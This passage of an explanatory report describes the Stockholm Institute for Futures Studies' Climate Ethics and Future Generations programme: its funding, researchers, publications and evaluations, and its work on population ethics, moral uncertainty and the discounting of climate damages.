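# The Climate Ethics and Future Generations Programme at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm

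## What was the programme, who took part and what did it produce?

Climate Ethics and Future Generations was a research programme at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS), an independent research foundation in Stockholm. It started in 2018 and held its final conference in 2023. Philosophers, political scientists, economists, sociologists and demographers studied what people now alive should do about climate change, given that their choices also affect who will live in the future and how many. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond (RJ), a Swedish foundation for the humanities and social sciences, funded the programme. Much of the work was in population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes that differ in how many people exist, who they are and how well they live.

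### A future population that is not fixed

Most theories of justice concern how to share benefits and burdens within a given group. Gustaf Arrhenius, the philosopher who led the programme, compares this to dividing a cake. In the Institute for Futures Studies interview *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, he explains that until the 1970s philosophers and economists argued about how to divide the cake and took the number of people at the table for granted.

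The grant application, *Climate ethics and future generations*, explains that climate policy undermines that assumption in two ways. First, different emissions policies will almost certainly lead to populations of different sizes, so anyone who compares two policies has to decide whether a larger population counts for a policy, against it, or not at all. The application quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, which had found no consensus on the value of population and thought this a serious difficulty for evaluating climate policy.

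The other concerns identity, which the applicants illustrated with a fuel tax. If a government keeps the tax low, people travel more than they would under a high one. Some meet partners they would not otherwise have met, and have children who would not otherwise have been born. Those children have children in turn, so the difference spreads. Emissions are also higher, so people born later live in a hotter world. The question is whether the low tax harmed someone whose life in that world is hard in some respects but worth living, given that this person would not have existed under a high tax.

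This is the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The reasoning needs three premises: that a policy harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been; that existing with a life worth living is no worse for a person than never existing; and that the person would not have existed under the other policy. Each is hard to deny. Together they imply that the low tax harms nobody who owes their existence to it and has a life worth living. (The third premise fails for people already alive, and for anyone who would have been born under either tax. They can still complain in the ordinary way, so the problem bites harder the further ahead one looks.)

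Arrhenius applies this to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they like so long as they harm no one else. A generation that wasted its resources and left behind only lives barely worth living would have done nothing wrong by that principle, which Arrhenius takes as evidence against it. In the same interview, the political theorist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns says the reasoning would also seem to excuse people from cutting emissions, a position Finneron-Burns considers "pretty controversial".

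Members of the programme tried several solutions to the non-identity problem. The philosophers Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell rejected the first premise, defending the idea that one can harm a person without making that person worse off. Melinda Roberts, also a philosopher, argued that the problem becomes manageable once one takes account of people's chances of coming into existence. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen asked whether the complaint might be one of discrimination instead of harm, and concluded that it could not, partly because of the non-identity problem itself. Another option is to hold that the low-tax future is worse, even though it is worse for nobody in it. But this requires ranking populations of different sizes, which leads to other paradoxes, such as the Repugnant Conclusion that a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

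### Three themes and several rival answers

The applicants divided the work into three themes. On population ethics, they asked whether it is bad if fewer people exist in the future, and whether a larger population can make up for a lower quality of life. On climate justice, they asked whether emissions can wrong future people without harming them, how to share the costs of climate policy within and between generations, and how, if at all, to represent future people in democratic decisions. The third theme, "from theory to practice", covered how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, how climate change affects population, and how people's attitudes might change.

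The plan was for different groups to each develop the best version of the ethical solution they favoured, rather than search for a single one. The programme would then study how to act rationally with some confidence in each. Bykvist's work on moral uncertainty, including a co-written book of that name, grew out of this part of the plan. The approach seems sensible in a field with so little agreement, but it was harder to reconcile with another aim. In the Institute for Futures Studies' launch announcement, *Unique research project on climate ethics and future generations*, Arrhenius promised results useful to politicians and other decision makers, who would find a set of rival theories harder to use than a recommendation.

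### Money and people

RJ granted the programme SEK 40,930,000 under reference M17-0372:1 (Arrhenius 2017, *Climate ethics and future generations*). Arrhenius, the director of IFFS, was principal investigator, and Bykvist and the political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström were the deputies. A steering committee that included the junior researchers met every month.

Most of the money went on salaries. The accounts that the three leaders submitted with the Institute for Futures Studies' *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021) show costs of SEK 24.6 million up to May 2021, of which 17.1 million was for staff. The staff list, which leaves out researchers paid entirely by other projects, shows that the grant paid 18 researchers in 2020, but their shares add up to slightly less than six full-time salaries. Hilary Greaves of Oxford had a 10 per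 cent contract, while the postdocs Campbell, Julia Mosquera and Paul Bowman each drew 75 per cent of a salary. So a good part of the research time RJ paid for was that of junior researchers employed at the institute.

The number of researchers depends on who is counted. The grant proposal listed 25, the launch announcement put the core group at 26, and Arrhenius's final report gives a core team of 33, about half of them based at IFFS. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Final Conference, 6–8 September 2023 Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), the programme's leaders spoke of more than 40. The project page, the Institute for Futures Studies' *Completed*, dates the programme to 2018–2023, but Mosquera and Torpman (2024), in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 6*, give 2018 to 2024, probably because that last volume appeared in 2024.

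The main participants, by discipline, were these:

| Discipline | Researcher | Main work in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | Gustaf Arrhenius | Paradoxes of population ethics; future people and democracy |
| | Krister Bykvist | Acting when unsure which moral theory is right |
| | Tim Campbell | The value of existence; whether to have children |
| | Julia Mosquera | Equality in populations of different sizes; disability; animals |
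| | Katharina Berndt Rasmussen | Discrimination and future generations |
| | H. Orri Stefánsson | Catastrophic risk and the precautionary principle |
| | Katie Steele | Decisions when some outcomes are still unimagined |
| | Joe Roussos | Climate-economy models and scientific advice |
| | Hilary Greaves | Optimum population; the far future |
| | Johan Gustafsson | Social contract theory and future people |
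| | Paul Bowman | Duties to put right past emissions |
| | Anders Herlitz | Choices between outcomes that resist comparison |
| | John Broome | How to value a person's life |
| | Melinda Roberts | The non-identity problem |
| | Wlodek Rabinowicz | Lives that no common scale can rank |
| Political science and theory | Göran Duus-Otterström | Liability for emissions and how to count them |
| | Simon Caney | Reforming democracy for the long term |
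| | Edward Page | Duties of those who profit from climate change |
| | Clare Heyward | Geoengineering; injustices that climate policies cause |
| | Elizabeth Finneron-Burns | What present people owe future people |
| | Robert Huseby | Fair burdens for people who have just enough |
| | Karin Bäckstrand | Climate governance after the Paris Agreement |
| Economics | Marc Fleurbaey, Stéphane Zuber | Discounting and the social cost of carbon |
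| | Partha Dasgupta | Optimum population under environmental limits |
| | Dean Spears (also a demographer) | Which population outcomes are feasible |
| Sociology | Malcolm Fairbrother | Surveys of public attitudes |
| Demography | Martin Kolk | How population size, growth and welfare interact |
| Psychology | Kirsti Jylhä | Climate change denial and climate emotions |

Bringing these people together cost more than planned. The Institute's earlier self-evaluation, *Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, lists SEK 773,567 in travel spending for 2018, against a budget of SEK 298,597. The programme's leaders defended the expense by arguing that researchers from different disciplines need time to learn each other's language and methods. At the opening conference, Bykvist ran a "speed-dating" session to match people whose work overlapped. The programme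 still stayed close to its overall budget, and the workshops moved online when the pandemic stopped visits to Stockholm.

### Articles, books and workshops

In the final report, Arrhenius counts 231 scientific articles, 70 chapters in anthologies and handbooks, and 11 books published or accepted for publication. Members also produced six volumes of working papers and held four conferences and 32 workshops, compared with the 12 workshops planned in the application. The programme led to 19 spin-off projects, some on catastrophic risk.

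These numbers are good evidence that the group was productive, but weaker evidence of what the grant itself brought about. The 2021 self-evaluation lists 203 publications. The programme's leaders acknowledged there that members had begun some of them before the programme started, though they called most of them new. The list also includes book reviews, at least one article entered twice under slightly different author names, and several papers that appear both as working papers and in their published form. Some of the demographic entries, such as a study of how birth order affects fertility in Swedish families, have little visible connection with climate. If the final totals were compiled in the same way, they count what the members wrote in those years, including work that RJ did not fund.

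In 2021 the programme's leaders counted 19 spin-off projects, of which nine had funding and ten were awaiting decisions. Arrhenius's final report also lists 19, but all with external funding. Perhaps the other applications succeeded, or new projects replaced failed ones. The size of the largest project is also unclear. The 2021 self-evaluation puts Bäckstrand's project on sustainable development partnerships at SEK 20 million from one funder in the main text and SEK 40 million from another in the appendix.

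The most substantial of the books is *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, a 648-page volume edited by Arrhenius, Bykvist and colleagues (2022). Its first part deals with ways out of the paradoxes, its second with the assumptions behind them, and its third with applications such as disability and reproductive rights. The editors had started on it before the programme began, and Oxford University Press paid the publication costs, so the handbook is only partly a product of the grant. Other books include *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Bykvist and Toby Ord; *What We Owe Future People*, by Finneron-Burns; and *Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, on decisions where some possibilities are unknown. Campbell co-edited *Ethics and Existence*, a collection of 20 new articles on questions that Parfit raised (Institute for Futures Studies, *New book to further the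 legacy of Derek Parfit*).

The working papers, which are free to download, covered a wide range of topics and were mostly early versions of articles meant for journals. The last volume opens with a paper in which Caleb Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that if artificial intelligence and other technology did most of the work, people would still have to share the remaining care work fairly.

### Reaching the public

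The writer Magnus Linton edited *Klimat och moral* ("Climate and morality"), a Swedish essay collection for general readers that Natur & Kultur published in 2021. Linton and eight researchers, most of them philosophers from the programme, wrote about questions such as whether there is enough time for democracy and whether individually negligible acts matter collectively. Campbell wrote a chapter on whether it is wrong to have children.

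The artists Lars Bergström and Mats Bigert addressed the subject in *Tipping Point* (2021), a large moving sculpture. Actors stand on platforms hung from rotating arms, and their movements rock the whole structure against counterweights, one of which is a slowly melting block of ice. Formas, a Swedish research funder, supported the work with SEK 1.8 million. In June 2022 the artists showed it in a Stockholm hangar alongside the UN environmental meeting Stockholm+50. Kunstkritikk's *Sharpen the focus, be more radical, lead the way, and do something* covered the event.

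The programme had a more direct connection to policy through Bäckstrand, who co-wrote the 2020 and 2021 reports of the Swedish Climate Policy Council. This doesn't show that the council or the government adopted any of the programme's ideas.

### Outside and inside judgements

Two British academics, Chris Armstrong of Southampton and Catriona McKinnon of Exeter, carried out the mid-term evaluation. In *Interim Report on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, they called the programme "innovative, ambitious, and extremely well-managed" and recommended continued funding. They were most impressed by the start it gave young researchers and by the cooperation between disciplines not known for working together.

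Their report is short and contains no explicit criticism. They stressed the continued importance of studying the public's considered judgements. The report also lists what they raised in the interview with the programme, and several of those points concern the world outside universities: how policymakers might use the work and how a planned handbook could help with that, how to reach non-governmental organisations, and how to get more coverage in the international press. One can reasonably read these points as a hint that the academic side was further along than the practical one.

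McKinnon later co-wrote a paper with the philosopher Stephen Gardiner for the final volume of working papers. They warn that plans to cool the planet artificially may favour the generation that carries them out. There is no sign that this collaboration influenced the evaluation, but climate ethics is a small field, so the evaluation is best read as the opinion of well-informed colleagues.

Armstrong and McKinnon also did not compare IFFS with other centres, which matters for the programme's own claim that it made IFFS a "world leading hub" for climate ethics. Arrhenius predicted something like it at the launch, the leaders declared it achieved after seventeen months, and the claim appeared again in the final report. The list of visitors and foreign collaborators makes it plausible that IFFS became an important meeting place, but nobody involved has offered the evidence needed to rank it against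 other centres.

The programme's leaders acknowledged shortcomings in their self-evaluations of 2019 and 2021, and listed the weaknesses in almost the same words each time. They wanted a better gender balance at the programme's events and had tried to improve it through recruitment and the choice of workshop dates. They had replaced the first coordinator with someone more experienced in scientific administration. They also named three subjects that they had left out of the application and now thought necessary: how to coordinate action against climate change, how governance shapes climate policy, and the psychology of climate change denial. Bäckstrand and Jylhä joined to cover the second and third, and Giulia Andrighetto, who studies social norms, to help with the first. In both self-evaluations, the leaders also reported that it was still hard to get people from different disciplines to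 write journal articles together.

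## How should we judge policies that change who and how many people will live?

Comparing populations of different sizes requires a population axiology, a theory that ranks populations from better to worse. The simplest is total utilitarianism, under which one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Suppose each life has a number for how well it goes for the person living it, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for them. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of 1 trillion. If 1.1 trillion people live at level 1, barely above zero, their total is 1.1 trillion, so under total utilitarianism theirs is the better world. However happy the smaller population is, a large enough population at level 1 will have a higher total and so count as better. This implication of total utilitarianism is called the Repugnant Conclusion.

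Average utilitarianism avoids this result but has a worse one. If 100 people live at level 100, adding ten people at −10, whose lives are not worth living, lowers the average to 90, while adding 100 people at level 10, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 55. By average utilitarianism's standard, it is therefore better to add the ten who suffer, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level utilitarianism, under which a life improves the world only if it goes better than some threshold, has the same problem. If the threshold is 10, a life at 5 counts as −5 and a life at −10 counts as −20, so adding five people at 5, whose lives are worth living, is worse than adding one who suffers at −10.

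### What an impossibility theorem shows

One could go on testing theories like this indefinitely. Arrhenius instead lists conditions that any acceptable theory should meet and proves that no theory can meet them all. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses five, which in plain words are:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.
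- General Non-Extreme Priority: giving enough people excellent lives, instead of lives barely worth living, is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives, at some level of suffering, such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living.
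- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population one starts with, there is some group of excellent lives that is at least as good an addition as a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Earlier theorems required a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which some philosophers are willing to accept. Weak Quality Addition is meant to rule out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept. Under that conclusion, a world of excellent lives can be worse than one in which any number of people suffer terribly, as long as enough others have lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism violates Weak Quality Addition, and average utilitarianism violates Weak Non-Sadism.

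The theorem shows that at least one of the five conditions or a background assumption is false, but it does not identify which. One background assumption is that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

A simpler theorem shows more clearly how the contradiction arises. It keeps Egalitarian Dominance and adds two conditions. Under Quantity, enough extra people can make up for a slight drop in everyone's well-being. Under Quality, there is some population of excellent lives that no number of lives barely worth living can be better than. By Quantity, some larger population at a slightly lower level of well-being is at least as good as that excellent population, and some still larger one, at a still lower level, is at least as good as that. After enough steps, the lives are barely worth living.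 By Egalitarian Dominance, making everyone in this last population a tiny bit better off is an improvement. The result is better than the excellent population, which contradicts Quality.

### Does uncertainty offer a way out?

Governments choose policies without knowing which population will follow, but the conditions above apply only to populations that are certain to result. In *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023) asked whether the paradoxes might disappear if one ranks uncertain policies instead. Game theory offers a precedent, since some games have an equilibrium only if the players may randomise.

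They compare population prospects, which specify the population that would result in each possible state of the world and the probability of each state. They use state-wise dominance to get from a ranking of populations to a ranking of prospects. If one prospect leads to at least as good a population as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. If it also leads to a better population in some state that might occur, it is better overall. For example, if Ann will have a horrible life under one policy whatever happens, and a second policy is the same except that it gives her a chance of an excellent life, the second policy is better.

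Now imagine a series of climate policies and two possible states, one in which the climate proves stable and one in which it proves sensitive to emissions:

| Policy | If the climate proves stable | If the climate proves sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| First | Population S | The excellent population |
| Second | Population S | A larger population, slightly worse off |
| Those in between | Population S | Ever larger populations, each slightly worse off |
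| Last | Population S | A vast population of lives barely worth living |

The choice of policy matters only if the climate proves sensitive, in which case the populations are those of the simple theorem. Quantity and Egalitarian Dominance imply that the last policy's population is better than the first's, while Quality implies that the first's is at least as good as the last's. State-wise dominance extends both judgements to the policies themselves, and the two judgements contradict each other. The contradiction follows whatever S is and however likely each state is, provided that both states are possible. Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove that any impossibility theorem about outcomes that are certain carries over to uncertain ones in this way.

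This rules out one way of avoiding the problem, but it does not make the original problem any harder. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, and so rejects Quality, can avoid the theorem about policies as easily as the one about populations. One might instead reject state-wise dominance out of concern for a fair distribution of chances, but this is less promising. Arrhenius and Stefánsson derive a further contradiction without assuming dominance, from conditions on how far one may trade the probability of a good outcome against the number of people.

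Uncertainty creates further problems. Suppose that one policy is certain to produce ten billion people at welfare level 100. Another has a 99 per cent chance of producing ten billion people at −100 and a 1 per cent chance of producing 200 trillion people at level 1. Weighted by probability, the total is 1.01 trillion for the gamble and 1 trillion for the safe policy. Total utilitarianism, which avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, therefore recommends the gamble, even though it will almost certainly produce misery. Average utilitarianism recommends gambles that will almost certainly produce a vast population with lives barely worth living, if they also carry a tiny chance of producing a population that is well off enough.

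Arrhenius and Stefánsson concede that this second problem comes largely from how expected value works and has little to do with population as such. It arises for any theory that sets no upper limit on the value of an outcome. They are sceptical of theories that set such a limit, but allow that their results may be a reason to reconsider.

### Do the paradoxes matter for climate policy?

A policymaker could ignore these questions if every plausible theory recommended the same policy. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) suggests that this may be true of climate change. If total and average utilitarianism both favour cutting emissions faster than is politically possible, then both recommend cutting them as fast as is possible, however much they differ on how bad it would be to cut them more slowly. Economists call this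 a corner solution, because the best option lies at the edge of what is feasible.

Budolfson and Spears (2022) also argue, in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, that climate policy cannot change population size quickly. Even if birth and death rates moved to replacement level overnight, there would be about 9 billion people in 2050, compared with 10 billion on the standard projection, because so many young people have yet to have children. Emissions would be about 10 per cent lower, but many climate scientists think they should be close to zero by then.

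But an earlier paper that Budolfson and Spears wrote with Scovronick and others, *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (2017), concluded that how one values population "importantly determines mitigation decisions". They used a standard climate-economy model to compare total utilitarianism with a version of average utilitarianism that adds up the average well-being in each period, and discounted future well-being under both. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Moving from the United Nations' low population projection to its high one raised this cost in 2025 by 85 per cent under total utilitarianism and by 5 per cent under average utilitarianism. The 85 per cent increase is comparable to the effect of commonly debated choices about discounting.

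Budolfson and Spears nevertheless cite the study in support of the corner solution, since the best carbon tax under either theory is higher than governments now impose and very likely higher than they could impose. The two readings are compatible, because the theories recommend different taxes and both may be out of reach. But the theories' agreement in practice then depends on a judgement about what is politically feasible, and it would end if cheap clean energy or a shift in opinion made the lower tax feasible. A corner solution also does not help an official who needs a figure for the social cost of carbon to decide whether to build a particular road.

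Arrhenius and colleagues' most realistic example, investment in the education and status of girls and women in poor countries, has a similar weakness. Such investment would improve lives, slow climate change and lead women to have fewer children. Every theory they discuss implies that this investment is good, but only because they assume that the milder climate allows more good lives in the future than the lower birth rate prevents. Without this assumption, total utilitarianism might imply that it is bad. Scovronick and colleagues found that slower population growth improves overall well-being under some ethical theories but not others.

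Arrhenius and colleagues' other response is to restrict the conditions to populations that could actually exist. The theorems allow populations of any size, but every real policy problem has an upper limit. That limit can be as high as 10<sup>58</sup>, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many human lives a superintelligent AI could simulate. They consider a theory in which a population's value is its average well-being multiplied by *g*(*n*), where *n* is the number of people. Up to the limit, *g*(*n*) equals *n*, so the theory matches total utilitarianism. Beyond it, *g*(*n*) levels off. They prove that this theory meets the restricted versions of an earlier set of Arrhenius's conditions and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that any population of excellent lives, however large, is worse than some population of lives barely worth living.

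They then raise a serious doubt about their own proof. If one excellent life is worth 100 lives barely worth living, the theory still ranks 10<sup>58</sup> such lives above any population of fewer than 10<sup>56</sup> excellent lives. The world of 1.1 trillion people at level 1 is also far below the limit, so it still ranks above ten billion people at level 100. Excluding that comparison would require a limit of about a trillion people. The restriction therefore removes the formal contradiction but leaves the kind of trade-off that people first objected to. Arrhenius and colleagues accept that new impossibility theorems may be found within the limit.

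### Should a theory have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?

Budolfson and Spears would drop the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because they think no plausible theory can meet it. Their argument depends on people whom the choice does not affect. If 1,000 people will live at a welfare level of −10 whatever anyone does, adding ten people at level 100 raises the average to about −9, while adding 10,000 people at level 1 raises it to zero. So even average utilitarianism, which seemed to avoid the conclusion, can favour many lives barely worth living over a few excellent ones. They prove similar results for a wide family of theories, and argue that if all of these theories imply some version of the conclusion, it cannot count against any one of them.

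Whether one agrees depends on whether these are versions of the same thing. Parfit compared whole populations, but in this example the extra lives look good mainly because they raise an average that existing misery pulls down. Arrhenius instead concluded from a similar result that a condition ruling out so many theories is too strong to serve as a test.

The argument also weakens Arrhenius's 2011 theorem less than Budolfson and Spears suggest. Weak Quality Addition requires only that, for any given existing population, *some* group of excellent lives would be a good enough addition. Average utilitarianism satisfies this condition. If 1,000 people are at −10, one can add a million people at level 100, and adding any number of lives at level 1 instead will not match the resulting average. So the theorem still applies to someone who gives up the original requirement.

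### Meeting the conditions to a degree

If no theory can meet all the conditions, perhaps some come closer than others. Bykvist wrote about this further option in a paper for the last volume of the programme's working papers, which Mosquera and Torpman edited. The economist and philosopher Geoffrey Brennan had suggested the same idea for a well-known impossibility theorem about voting.

Bykvist tests it on Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Population A contains ten people at level 100. A+ contains the same ten and another 10,000 at level 1. Z contains 10,010 people at level 2. A+ seems better than A, since it only adds lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since everyone in it is equally well off and its total and average are both higher. But to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, A must be better than Z, which makes the three judgements cyclic.

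To measure how far a theory departs from these judgements, Bykvist uses Kemeny distance, the minimum number of steps needed to turn one ranking into another. Going from "better" to "equally good" is one step, and going from "better" to "worse" is two. Three populations can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. The closest rankings are A+ > A > Z, Z > A+ > A, and A > Z > A+, which each reverse one judgement and so have a distance of 2. Every ranking with a tie has a distance of 3, and those that reverse two judgements have a distance of 4.

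These are the three familiar positions, each of which gives up one condition, so the method leaves the decision maker with the original choice. It does exclude any theory with a tie, including the view that adding people makes the world neither better nor worse. But this outcome depends on Bykvist's simplified condition that A+ is better than A, whereas the usual condition is only that A+ is at least as good. Under that weaker condition, and Bykvist's own rule for measuring distance from it, A > Z > A+ is the sole winner, with a distance of 1. If one also relaxes the last judgement, requiring only that Z is not better than A, five rankings share first place, and three of them contain ties.

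Bykvist suggests breaking ties by giving more weight to violations that are severe or that occur in realistic cases. How to weigh severity against realism remains an open question, and Bykvist admits that the search might end in another impossibility theorem.

### Acting on several theories at once

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat doubt about ethics much like doubt about facts. Where the theories are comparable, one should multiply the value of an option under each theory by one's confidence in that theory, add up the results and choose the option with the highest sum. Bykvist's paper for Mosquera and Torpman includes a small case with three theories, one for each of the three surviving rankings. With confidence levels of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, it works out like this:

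| Population | Theory that accepts the Repugnant Conclusion (30%) | Theory that rejects mere addition (50%) | Theory that ranks A+ above Z (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A comes out best. The main objection is that this result depends on the units used for each theory. Doubling every number in the column for the theory that accepts the Repugnant Conclusion leaves that theory's ranking and relative gaps unchanged, but A now scores 1.3, A+ scores 1.1 and Z scores 1.8, so Z comes out best. The method therefore needs an exchange rate between theories, and it is hard to see what could fix one. Large populations make the problem worse. On the total view, value grows without limit as good lives are added, while an average does not grow with numbers, so for most exchange rates even slight confidence in the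 total view decides the result if the population is large enough.

Bykvist thinks comparisons between theories sometimes make sense but acknowledges that this is controversial. For theories that can't be compared, the book proposes rules that resemble voting.

Budolfson and Spears make a more modest proposal that borrows from ordinary policy analysis. They multiply *n*<sup>α</sup>, where *n* is population size, by the amount by which average well-being exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is average utilitarianism when α is 0 and total utilitarianism when α is 1. Analysts can run their model with values of α in between and see whether the recommendation changes. That would at least show policymakers which decisions depend on population ethics, though someone would still have to choose between the recommendations when they differ.

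### What laypeople prefer

All these arguments start from what seems plausible to philosophers. Fairbrother, Campbell, Bykvist and Arrhenius ran an experiment that asked laypeople to compare three imaginary futures, two at a time. A has a small number of very good lives. A+ has those lives and many more that are barely worth living. B has a large and perfectly equal population, with more total well-being than A but a lower average. Most participants preferred A to A+, A to B, and B to A+.

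These majority choices form a consistent ranking, with A first and A+ last. The paradox does not arise because most participants rejected the step from A to A+. The experiment is less informative about why they rejected it. The extra people in A+ have poor lives and are much worse off than the others, so a dislike of inequality and a preference for quality over quantity would lead to the same answer. Indifference to adding people seems a less likely explanation, because *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments in which the 5,776 participants tended to think it good to create new happy people. A majority for each choice also does not mean that most individuals hold the whole ranking, or that the ranking is correct.

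### A limit on the right to have children

In *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022) approach population through rights, so they can reach a conclusion without ranking populations. They start from the fact that people cannot have children above the replacement level for ever. If every woman had three children who survived to have children of their own, each generation would be about one and a half times the size of the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, a generation would be 58 times the size of the first. Eventually people would have to have fewer children than their ancestors did. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' summary, large inequalities between generations in the opportunity to have children would appear quickly.

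Campbell and colleagues conclude that any universal right to have children must be one that everyone, including people not yet born, can exercise together, and that it must respect equality between generations. A universal right to have more children than replacement requires seems to fail both conditions. This does not mean that a couple with four children does anything wrong, since others may have one or none. It also does not imply that the world is about to run out of room, and Budolfson and Spears cite projections in which the population peaks around 2100. The conclusion matters more for governments that encourage large families by appealing to a universal right.

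## How should we weigh the distant future and the risk of catastrophe?

Cutting emissions costs money now, but most of the benefit comes decades or centuries later. Economists compare the two using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which benefits and costs count for less the further in the future they are. A benefit of 100 units a century from now counts for about 27 today at a rate of 1.3 per cent, but for less than 1 at 5 per cent. A policy that looks worthwhile at the lower rate can therefore look like a waste of money at the higher one.

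### What goes into a discount rate

Most economists start from the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = pure time preference + growth rate × η

Here η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much well-being from one more unit, and if η is 2, they get a quarter as much. Pure time preference gives future well-being less weight simply because it comes later.

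The growth term has a simple rationale. As Gollier (2024) explains in *Discounting*, we discount because we dislike inequality and are used to believing that future generations will be wealthier. To take a unit of consumption from people now alive and give it to richer descendants is to move it from the poor to the rich. Some invented figures show how the parts combine:

| Pure time preference | Growth per year | η | Discount rate | Value today of 100 units in a century |
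|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1 | 1.3% | 27 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 5% | 0.8 |
| 0% | 2% | 2 | 4% | 2 |
| 0% | −0.5% | 2 | −1% | 273 |

Philosophers object most to pure time preference. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as that of someone equally well off today. When people are born seems no better a reason to discount their well-being than where they are born. Some economists defend a small positive rate because future generations may never exist, which is a claim about probability, not about whose well-being matters. Others worry that without a positive rate, people alive today would have to give up almost everything for the far larger number who come later.

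But dropping pure time preference raises the 5 per cent case in the table only from 0.8 to 2 units, since most of that rate comes from growth and η. If climate change makes future people poorer, as in the last row, the growth term becomes negative and a benefit to them counts for more than the same benefit today.

In *Discounting and Intergenerational Ethics*, Zuber and Fleurbaey argue that people who disagree about the discount rate are often arguing about two ethical issues at once: whether to treat all generations equally, and how much priority to give the worse off. Under utilitarianism the two issues are separate, because impartiality bears on pure time preference and priority to the worse off bears on η. In climate policy, impartiality favours doing more for future people, while priority to the worse off favours doing less for them if they will be richer and more if they will be poorer.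 So someone who thinks a discount rate is too high needs to say which part of it is wrong.

Zuber and Fleurbaey add that discounting is not specific to utilitarianism, since a discount rate describes the social value of transferring income to future generations under any theory of how to value the transfer. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, had already proposed a family of alternatives to utilitarianism. For each possible future, one finds the level of well-being that, if every generation had it, would be just as good as that future's unequal distribution. One then averages those levels, weighted by probability.

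Concern for equality between generations can favour the policy with the greater risk of a common disaster. Suppose that under one policy two generations will either both be at level 100 or both at 25, with equal chances. Under another, one generation will be at 100 and the other at 25, and each is equally likely to be the better off. A utilitarian is indifferent, since the expected total is 125 either way. But if having one generation at 100 and one at 25 is only as good as having both at 50, the second policy scores 50 and the first scores 62.5.

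All these examples discount the future at a constant annual rate, which economists call exponential discounting. Steele defended this form against the philosopher Craig Callender in a paper for Roussos, Spears and colleagues' *Studies on climate ethics and future generations vol. 3* (2021). The usual argument for it is that other forms lead people to abandon their own plans. Imagine a government that halves the weight of everything in the future, however near or far. Today it favours a project that will cost 80 in 2050 and yield 100 in 2060, because it counts the cost as 40 and the benefit as 50. In 2050 the cost is no longer in the future and counts as 80, while the benefit still counts as 50, so the government cancels the project although it has learned nothing new. This argument doesn't determine how high the rate should be, since a rate of zero is also constant.

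### Disaster in climate-economy models

Discount rates are mainly used in integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate. Economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces later output. The analyst looks for the policy that gives the highest discounted well-being over the whole period. The Cato Institute's *How Should We Value Future* describes the results as very sensitive to the assumed rate, and gives the best-known example. The Stern Review, written by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government in 2006, recommended aggressive action. William Nordhaus replied in 2007 with smaller estimates of future damage from his own model, DICE.

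The early models also followed a single path for the climate, which left out unlikely but extreme outcomes. How much this matters depends again on η. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that warming reduces consumption by 2 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that it reduces it by 80 per cent. The expected loss is then 2.8 per cent of consumption, and the disaster accounts for less than a third of it. But with η at 2, the disaster accounts for about two-thirds of the expected loss of *well-being*, because losing consumption matters more when people have little left. A high η therefore gives more weight to catastrophic risks, even though it gives less weight to the future if people grow richer.

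Later modellers have added random shocks such as tipping points. The programme's own contribution here came late, mostly through new projects. Arrhenius lists catastrophic climate risk and the ethics of positive discount rates in integrated assessment models among the questions that spin-off projects took up. The Institute for Futures Studies also credits Fleurbaey and colleagues with the argument that cost-benefit analysis of climate policy can include values other than well-being. An analyst who included them would still be multiplying values by probabilities, and several scholars doubt that this is the right way to treat a catastrophe.

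### Can one make precaution precise?

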